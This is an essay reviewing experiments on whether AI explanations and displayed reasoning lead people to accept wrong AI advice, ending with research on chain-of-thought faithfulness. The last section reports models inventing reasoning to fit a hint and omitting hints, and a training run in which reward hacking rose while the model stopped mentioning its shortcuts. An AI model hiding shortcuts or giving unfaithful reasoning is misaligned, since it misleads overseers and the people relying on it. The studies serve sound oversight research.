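Psychologists of persuasion distinguish two ways of responding to a message. People who are willing and able to think about it weigh its arguments, while others go by surface features, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo called these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion, and Shelly Chaiken, in a similar theory, called them systematic and heuristic processing. On this view, the paragraph under "reject" can sway a busy reviewer simply because it looks like a reason.

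If that is right, explanations should make people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, without helping them tell the two apart. A poor reason should persuade people about as well as a good one, but only when they have little motivation to think it through.

The usual evidence is an experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

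| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason raised agreement as much as the real one for a small favour, but did not raise it for a large one. Popular retellings usually leave out the result for the large favour. The small-favour result is also weaker than its fame suggests, because the gap between 60% and 93% amounts to five people. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points more for small favours than for large ones, with a standard error of 19 points, so the contrast that the theory depends on could well be noise. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the procedure with somewhat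 different wording and did not reproduce the result. People agreed less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason given.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain its recommendations were. The other ten saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. The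 app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

With groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap as large as none versus four about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that users would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The group without explanations saw no such promise, and three people who refused the salad mentioned it. The four who accepted may have believed this claim about quality, rather than responded merely to being given a reason.

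A larger experiment had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. The participants then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half the time. One group also saw fluent explanations that had nothing to do with the predictions, because ChatGPT had written them around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people followed the AI in this group than in the group without explanations, and they were more critical of its performance, yet they reported trusting it more. The people who saw explanations had already done better on their own (70% correct against 63%) and taken longer, so the groups were not well matched. Only 31 participants filled in the trust questionnaire. Still, the result counts against the idea that any plausible paragraph works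 as a cue.

The length of an explanation may affect people's trust more reliably than whether it gives a reason. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

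### The feeling of having understood

People can also stop checking because they think they have understood. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step explanation of how they worked. Afterwards people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this tendency to overestimate one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth.

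Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They gave people without technical training feature scores for individual predictions and asked them to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

In the diet app example, two of the ten people who got no explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data. So did six of the ten who got real explanations and eight of the ten who got empty ones, which had told them nothing about it. Fisher, Goddu and Keil, whose work Marcoccia and colleagues cite, similarly found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things.

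An explanation of this sort should raise people's confidence in their decisions more than their accuracy. Having them use their understanding, for example by predicting the AI's advice on the next case, should counter this. Rozenblit and Keil, like Chromik and colleagues, studied how well people think they understand something, so it is still an inference that this feeling of understanding leads people to accept wrong advice.

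### Reading in place of looking

People who are given reasons may not gather their own evidence. A reviewer who reads that an applicant's personal statement is vague may not open it. The reviewer may move on to the next file knowing that they haven't read the statement, so this doesn't depend on an illusion.

If people use explanations in place of evidence, we would expect those who are given an explanation to spend less time on the original material. We would also expect them to be especially bad at noticing what the explanation leaves out, because it directs their attention only to what it mentions. Forming a judgement before seeing the advice should protect them.

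There is good evidence that AI help as a whole makes people less critical. Without payment, Marcoccia's participants got 27.5% of the film questions right on their own and 9.2% with the AI, so the AI must have replaced some answers that people knew or could have worked out. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse in a later test without it. A version that made students state their reasoning before it gave answers largely avoided the loss. Koch also reviews a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting in more.

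None of these studies separates the effect of reading the AI's reasons from the effect of having its answer. People given only an answer can accept it instead of looking for evidence, as the film questions show. The reasons may add nothing to this effect, or they may lead some readers to go back and check them against the evidence.

### Belief in the system's competence

An explanation can also raise people's opinion of the system. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), adding an explanation raised people's ratings of a system's reliability and competence, and overall trust scores rose whether the explanation was a set of rules, a picture or prose. If people believe the AI is right more often, they have less reason to check any one answer.

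An explanation can make a system seem more or less accurate. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier whose explanations either did or did not make sense to a human reader. When the explanations made little sense, people underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation lowered trust in a highly accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in a very inaccurate one. So this mechanism should lead to overreliance mainly when explanations match how people would reason themselves, as a language model's prose usually does.

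Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose that explanations increase and reduce scrutiny at the same time. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's classification. About half the participants also saw feature scores. The researchers tampered with some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. At the end, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

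The analysis traced how perceived transparency was related to the number of times people gave up a right answer for wrong advice:

- Directly, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer of these bad switches (−0.255).
- They also thought it more competent, which went with more bad switches (+0.211).
- They held it more responsible for the outcome, which went with more bad switches again (+0.217).

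The three figures add up to +0.173, so the harmful paths outweighed the helpful one. The total for good switches, in which right advice corrected a wrong answer, was almost the same, at +0.174. People seem to have become more willing to follow the AI in general, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Matschak and colleagues suggest that explanations may act as a "persuasive cue".

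These paths are correlations, though. The experiment randomised only whether people saw an explanation, and that was barely related to bad switches (a correlation of 0.105) or to rated competence (0.097). Correlations that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200. Participants also rated the AI's competence after making their decisions, so those who had often followed it may have called it competent to justify themselves. The study makes the double effect plausible, and its idea about responsibility is worth testing properly, but it doesn't show that explanations caused either part of the effect.

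### Checking when it is cheap and pays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reject the idea that overreliance is simply how minds work. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what it might gain them. A simple inequality captures the choice. A person should check when

(*q* − *p*) × *V* > *C*

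Here *p* is the person's estimate of the probability that the advice is right, and *q* is the probability of reaching the right answer after checking. *V* is what a right answer is worth to the person, and *C* is the verification cost. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and checking always reveals the truth. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents of effort. If it earns one cent, checking is worth only 0.2 cents, and most people would reasonably not bother.

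Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people in five studies. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time suggested an exit. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or spelled out in words ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The researchers varied the size of the maze (10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares), the form of the explanation and the bonus for each right answer.

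| Change | Overreliance | Estimated effect (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, prediction-only advice | Rose | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Highlighted route added, easy maze | No clear change | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
| Highlighted route added, medium maze | No clear change | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Highlighted route added, hard maze | Fell | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
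| Highlighted route instead of written, medium maze | Fell | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
| Highlighted route instead of written, hard maze | Fell | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | Fell | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

The estimates are in the statistical model's units, not percentage points, but their signs fit the inequality. In an easy maze, people can check the answer at a glance, so a highlighted route saves them almost no effort. In a hard maze, they would have to solve the whole maze to check the answer without the route, but with it they only need to follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. Written directions save little effort because the reader has to trace every step. Checking was easiest for the fifteen people who saw a route that turned blue as soon as it had crossed a wall, and none of them followed wrong advice.

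The last study asked 76 people to choose between getting 100 credits and a suggestion alone, or fewer credits and a suggestion with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits, worth roughly two cents, for a highlighted route than for written directions.

Some of these results could occur even if people weren't weighing whether to check the AI's answer. A line through a wall is easy to see, so people may notice the error without having decided to look for it. And every tester had solved the easy mazes unaided, which left little overreliance for an explanation to reduce. The bonus is better evidence of a choice, because it changed people's reason to look without changing the maze or the route. Maze answers are also unusually easy to verify, since any route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct, whereas feature scores don't prove that a loan decision or a diagnosis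 is right.

### Where the accounts disagree

The effect of payment does not decide between the accounts, because theories of persuasion also predict that people think harder when more is at stake. It does count against a fixed bias that no incentive can change. Other situations distinguish the accounts more clearly.

| Situation | Cost–benefit account | Cue account | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that are laborious to check | Same overreliance as prediction-only advice | More overreliance | No difference in the mazes |
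| Reasons that are quick to check | Less overreliance where the task is hard | Little change, since people don't examine them | Less overreliance in hard mazes |
| Empty or baseless reasons | No effect, unless they change beliefs about accuracy | More acceptance | More acceptance in the diet app, less with the Eurovision songs |

The written directions are the most direct test of whether the mere presence of reasons makes people trust an answer, and the results favour the cost–benefit account. At every level of difficulty, people who had the directions followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw only the suggestion. But "left, left, up, right" hardly resembles an argument. Participants had also seen the AI make mistakes while practising with feedback, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed features of the task that tend to raise trust. A fluent paragraph from a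 system that people already think well of might still make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

The cost–benefit account fits the film questions less well. If people consulted the AI because they thought it was probably right, paying them for accuracy should have made them consult it more, since asking took only a click, but they consulted it less. Payment seems to have made people doubt the AI as well as care more about the answer. This is closer to the persuasion theories, in which motivation leads people to examine what they would otherwise have accepted.

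The accounts also conflict less than their authors suggest, because the inequality depends on the person's own estimates of *p*, *q*, *V* and *C*, and an explanation can distort any of them. A reviewer impressed by the system's competence overestimates *p*. One who feels they understand the case may think they have already checked it. One who holds the system responsible for the outcome has less to lose from a mistake, which lowers *V*. Only a change in *C* depends on whether the explanation makes errors easier to find.

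This leads to a prediction that Vasconcelos and colleagues did not test. Suppose a well-written rationale raises a reviewer's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%, while checking the transcript takes as long as before. The reviewer now expects half as many errors, so the expected gain from checking falls by half. A reviewer who sensibly weighs that gain against the time checking takes will check fewer files, and if the AI is no more accurate than it was, more of its errors will get through.

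## Do explanations make people accept more wrong advice in laboratory experiments?

In laboratory experiments, explanations often make people accept more wrong advice, but they rarely make people's decisions less accurate on average. Both can be true because an explanation that makes advice sound better usually makes people accept more right advice too, and in most experiments the AI is right much more often than wrong.

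### A fairer test

Until about 2020, experiments seemed to show that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, re-examined these experiments and found that the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51.1% right alone and 74.6% right with explained advice, but the AI alone got 87.0% right. When the AI is this much more accurate than people, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

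Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online, with about 100 in each condition of the final experiments.

| Task | Items | AI accuracy | Accuracy of unaided people in a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review mostly positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Is this book review mostly positive or negative? | 50 | 84% | 85% |
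| Law-school admission questions with four options | 20 | 65% | 67% |

Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some people saw only this. For the reviews, others also saw highlighting on the words that LIME scored as most important, either for the AI's answer alone or for both possible answers. An "adaptive" version highlighted one side when the AI was confident and both sides when it was not. Highlighting cannot show a logical argument, so the researchers wrote narrative explanations for the law-school questions. They shortened a preparation book's explanations of the right answers to at most two sentences and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong answers.

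Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by just copying the AI, because it was right 84% of the time.

People with AI help did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not detectably improve their performance further. On the beer reviews, people got 89% right when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighting that supported the AI's answer. Judging by the spread of scores, the highlighting could have lowered accuracy by as much as about two and a half percentage points or raised it by as much as about half a point.

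The average combined two opposite changes. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the law-school questions they also made people less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the reviews and wrong on 8, so a one-point gain in accuracy on right advice cancels a loss of about five points on wrong advice. People could therefore become much worse at catching the AI's errors without any visible change in their overall score.

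The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong there, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found these errors easy to spot and learned to discount the AI. Participants' own accounts support this, as 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law-school questions. The researchers proposed this interpretation after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the tasks differed in other ways.

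Few participants said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, as designers hope. Of the 138 coded written accounts that mentioned using the explanations, only 17 described such checks, and another 29 described using the highlighting to skim the text faster. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with adaptive explanations chosen by an expert, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve their decisions.

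The experiment changed how researchers think about explanations, but its best-known finding is less secure than its size suggests. Each participant saw only seven or eight pieces of wrong advice, and everyone who did the same task saw the same ones. Bansal and colleagues tested the differences in overall accuracy, but they plotted the separate results for right and wrong advice without testing them. The comparison condition was also hard to improve on because it showed the AI's confidence, which already helps people somewhat to tell right advice from wrong, and 90 participants mentioned relying on it.

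### What the averages show

Around the same time, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result with two real datasets. The AI's predictions generally made people more accurate, but the evidence on whether explanations added anything was inconclusive. Three meta-analyses have since combined the results of many such experiments.

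Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found nine articles that reported enough detail to combine. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles. Both covered classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked more broadly whether people and AI together do better than either alone. They included experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, whether or not the AI gave explanations.

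All three report standardised differences, which are the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. On Bansal's beer reviews, the standard deviation was five or six percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 would be about half a percentage point.

| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Evidence | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
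| Advice with an explanation against advice without one | Schemmer and colleagues | 11 comparisons, 999 observations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| The same | Haag | 7,706 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Advice with an explanation against no AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 33 comparisons, 5,083 participants | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| The same | Haag | 4,589 participants | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| People with AI against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 106 experiments, 370 effects | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
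| People with AI against whichever was better alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 106 experiments, 370 effects | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

AI advice makes people considerably more accurate, but explaining the advice adds little or nothing. Even the small benefit Haag found is doubtful. The estimate was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for instance because of how they assigned people to groups or excluded participants, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature scores, similar cases and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer.

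The average effect is near zero, but Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so some explanations may do substantial harm and others substantial good. They also left Bansal's experiments out of their comparison of explained with unexplained advice, because they counted a confidence figure as a kind of explanation.

More importantly, these meta-analyses pooled data on how well people performed, not how often they accepted wrong advice. They are good evidence that explanations rarely change average accuracy by much, but they don't show whether explanations affect overreliance.

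Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but this depended mainly on which was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into them and more into how people and AI divide the work.

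Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is premature. They checked whether participants in the same 74 papers were told the right answer after each case, and they were in only ten. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When participants got both, people and AI together tended to do better (0.30), though the range of plausible values included zero. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations help once people can find out from experience when the AI is reliable.

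This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it compares only 24 effects with feedback to 148 without, and none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. Feedback also doesn't always prevent overreliance. Bansal's participants got it after every item, and explanations still made them worse at rejecting wrong advice on two of the three tasks.

### Rationales written by language models

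Most of the pooled experiments used highlighting, feature scores or examples. A language model's paragraph of reasons is easier to read and may be more persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such paragraphs change people's decisions, and whether more persuasive wording has a larger effect.

They asked 320 people to make one of two predictions. Half judged from a short table of facts whether a secondary-school student would pass a course, and half judged whether an American adult earned more than $108,000 a year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made a prediction for each case and was right about 67% to 69% of the time on the students and 72% to 76% on the incomes. For each task, the researchers assigned 40 people to each of four conditions:

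- prediction-only advice
- a neutral rationale, for which the prompt simply asked for an explanation
- a mildly persuasive rationale, for which it asked for "a persuasive style"
- an extremely persuasive rationale, for which it asked for a style of propaganda and logical fallacies

One of the cases was a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week. The neutral rationale for predicting a high income cited the manager's job, degree and investment gains, and explained away the short hours by noting that executives often receive bonuses and shares. The extreme version described the manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three kinds of rationale were similar in average length. They appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read them. Each participant judged 20 cases, rated their confidence in each decision and then learned the right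 answer.

Marusich and colleagues predicted before collecting data that more persuasive rationales would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), and people's confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well in all of them. How often people followed the AI did differ (p = 0.03), but it was highest with the neutral rationale, the only one that increased reliance significantly over prediction-only advice (p = 0.03). The increase with the mildly persuasive rationale was not significant (p < 0.09), and reliance dropped off again with the extreme one.

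Stronger persuasion therefore does not necessarily mean more reliance. The propaganda may have made people suspicious, as they took longer to decide after reading it. However, the researchers varied how persuasive the language was meant to sound, which may differ from how persuasive readers found it. They also report no significant difference in reliance between the neutral and extreme rationales, so the results do not show that extreme wording protects people.

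The increase in reliance seems to have come largely from people following more wrong advice. When people saw only the AI's predictions, they followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones, and this gap was smaller when they also read a rationale. The rationales may therefore have made people less discerning as well as more willing to follow advice. But Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis and report no significance test for it, and each person saw only about six wrong predictions. Fewer people also outperformed the AI with the two persuasive rationales (23% and 24%) than with the neutral one (31%) or none (30%), but this difference was not statistically significant.

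The unchanged accuracy also needs careful interpretation. With 80 people per condition and 20 decisions each, chance would typically shift the difference between two conditions by about one and a half percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a true gain or loss of three points. It rules out a dramatic effect on accuracy, but not a smaller one that would still matter over thousands of decisions.

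Cited sources may affect people differently from explanations. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, while sources helped people reject more of the wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

But sources help only people who check them. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing headphones or a flat. One recommendation broke a requirement the user had stated, and another contradicted its source. Six people noticed the broken requirement and only one noticed the contradiction.

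Zheng and colleagues' main experiment suggests that a chatbot can make people less critical without giving reasons. They asked 180 people to review a chatbot's recommendations, two out of three of which broke a stated requirement. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. These people spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They also felt better understood, although their general trust in the chatbot was no higher. The chatbot's answers took account of those preferences, so people may have been responding to a better fit as well as to the questions. Still, features other than explanations may also make people less vigilant if they make an assistant seem attentive.

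### The length of an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from language models make people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't show whether people act on the extra confidence.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the length of a language model's answer affects how well people catch errors in it. They showed 24 professionals a model's answers to 15 questions from a standard critical thinking test and asked them whether each answer was right. Each answer consisted of a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, a format close to displayed reasoning. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the analysis, so the steps led to the opposite conclusion.

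The researchers sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The first two columns of figures come from their statistical model. The last column is d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from the first two.

| Length of answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.5% | 75.5% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 81.1% | 45.8% | 0.99 |
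| Long | 79.5% | 69.3% | 0.32 |

People accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones when the answers were short. They did better with medium-length answers and worse again with long ones. Friedman and colleagues call medium length a potential "sweet spot" and recommend limiting the length of answers unless users ask for more detail.

The evidence for a best length is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, an average of just over two per length, so one obvious error among the medium-length answers could have produced the peak. The gap between medium and long answers could also plausibly be due to chance. Friedman and colleagues did not write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the effect of length cannot be separated from that of question difficulty. They also had no group that worked without the AI.

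The more reliable finding is that people often accepted a conclusion that contradicted the reasoning above it. Some noticed and wrote that the answer seemed to switch at the end. But on short and long answers, participants rejected fewer than half of the errors, even though the reasoning contained everything they needed to catch the mistake.

### How general is the effect?

Explanations do not always make people accept more wrong advice. People accepted less of it when they saw highlighted routes through hard mazes, and they followed the AI less when it gave irrelevant paragraphs about Eurovision songs. Casolin and colleagues found that none of the explanations they tested improved reliance compared with giving the prediction alone. They also describe earlier work with mixed results. Humer and colleagues found that showing people similar images helped them identify wrong advice, while Cabitza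 and colleagues analysed four of their own studies and found that people gave in to wrong advice more when it came with an explanation. Increased acceptance of wrong advice is therefore a common result, but it depends on the task and the explanation.

Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers, who do small online tasks for modest pay and may have little reason to check advice. Marusich's participants received five dollars whatever they decided. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to experts making high-stakes decisions, such as medical diagnoses. But poor motivation can't be the only explanation. Bansal and colleagues paid for accuracy, and Friedman and colleagues' participants were professionals in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare who earned $70 an hour.

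The artificial tasks are a more serious problem, particularly in Marusich's experiment. A student who works hard and has never failed a course may still fail this one, and nothing in the table of facts would reveal it. The rationales mostly repeated facts that participants could already see, so people could not use them to find mistakes the way a university reviewer could by opening a transcript. The experiment therefore shows more about how prose affects people's guesses than about whether it helps them check the advice. Marusich and colleagues chose tasks based on realistic situations that ordinary people understand, and used two so that the results would not depend on a single dataset, but both tasks share this weakness. The law-school questions are a better test, because a careful reader can work out the answer.

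Experimenters also decide how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong on 16% of Bansal's reviews, about 30% of Marusich's cases and 47% of Friedman's questions. Bansal and colleagues argue that matching the AI's accuracy to people's gives explanations their best chance of helping. If explanations do not help when people and the AI can correct each other, they are even less likely to help when one is far better than the other. This is a good reason to take the lack of benefit seriously, but the average accuracy in these experiments cannot be used to predict what would happen with an AI that makes fewer mistakes.

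Language models have also improved since Marusich and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their rationales. When they gave the same prompts to two later models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the persuasive wording varied between conditions in much the same way, so they don't expect newer models to change the results substantially. The comparison supports this for the style of the text, but they did not test how people respond to the newer models' rationales.

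As models improve, experiments that report only average accuracy will also make merely persuasive explanations look more useful. For example, an explanation might make people accept five percentage points more of both right and wrong advice on a yes-or-no task. Their accuracy would then rise by two points if the AI is right 70% of the time, and by four and a half points if it is right 95% of the time. In both cases, they would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

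## Does showing a model's reasoning help people use what they alone know?

In most of the experiments so far, the person and the AI had the same facts. At work, people often know something the AI does not. Suppose the university reviewer has interviewed an applicant and learned that a long illness caused the fall in final-year grades. The system has only the transcript, so it cannot allow for the illness however well it reasons. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning helps people use such knowledge. People gained slightly less from their own knowledge when they saw the AI's reasoning than when they saw only its recommendation.

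### Why private knowledge matters

People can also correct an AI by reasoning better than it does, but that advantage shrinks as models improve. Private knowledge is a stronger reason to keep a person in the decision, because even a much better model cannot use a fact it does not have.

The reviewer could type the illness into the system, and then the knowledge would no longer be private. But people first have to realise that the system lacks what they know, and they often find it hard to put into words what they learned from meeting someone. Chen and colleagues suggest that future systems might ask users what they know before making a recommendation.

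Average accuracy can hide the loss of this knowledge. Suppose the system is right about 950 applications in 1,000, and the reviewer knows something decisive about 30 of the 50 applicants it gets wrong. If the reviewer corrects 20 of those 30 errors and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. If a persuasive explanation reduces the corrections from 20 to 14, accuracy is still 96.4%, but the reviewer's contribution has fallen by almost a third. The six extra mistakes affect applicants with unusual circumstances, whom human review is supposed to protect.

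### Reasoning before an answer and reasons given after it

When a model explains an answer afterwards, the explanation has to support a conclusion already reached. Displayed reasoning comes before the answer, so it may show the model trying one approach, finding a problem and changing course. Chen and colleagues point out that developers have models reason to get better answers, not to persuade readers. Any doubt visible in the reasoning could help readers see which recommendations to question, much as visible inconsistencies led people to follow fewer wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

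Seeing a model's reasoning could be especially useful to someone with private knowledge, because it may show what the recommendation depends on. Suppose a system recommends rejecting an applicant because of falling grades, and the reviewer knows the applicant was ill at the time. The reviewer then has good grounds to overrule it. But this benefit depends on the reasoning being faithful. If it mentions the grades when the recommendation was really based on the applicant's school, the reviewer will correct for the wrong thing.

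In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what faithful reasoning requires. Replacing any step with its opposite should be able to change the answer. The answer should depend on the steps, and the steps should include every factor that was critical to the answer. They also ask for sound logic, though less strictly, since the model's actual reasoning may have been bad.

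Reasoning can fail these tests and still read well. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model produced a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value to fit. In another example, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change.

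Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and looking at cases where the hint changes the model's answer. If the reasoning does not mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the answer. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though they cite a warning that such tests can overstate how unfaithful the reasoning is.

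Other models acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, and the rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. These rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) similarly found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

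One of Young's results supports showing the reasoning. Models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of their final answers, by a keyword count. Someone who read only the answer and its justification would usually have missed the hint's influence. But many users never see the full reasoning, because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show them a summary instead.

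Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The quoted results concern reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. During training, mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of them in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, but it shows how a developer could make reasoning look better while making it less informative.

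### What readers get from displayed reasoning

Even faithful reasoning helps only if readers can tell what the answer depends on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a reasoning text had influenced later ones, then compared their answers with the measured effects of altering the text. People were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

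Readers are also poor at noticing what is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. People reported an error in 69% of texts that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those that skipped an important step or fact. They also reported errors in 16% of texts that had none, so some of the detections were probably false alarms. A reviewer with private knowledge faces a similar problem, because a recommendation may read well without the fact that only the reviewer knows.

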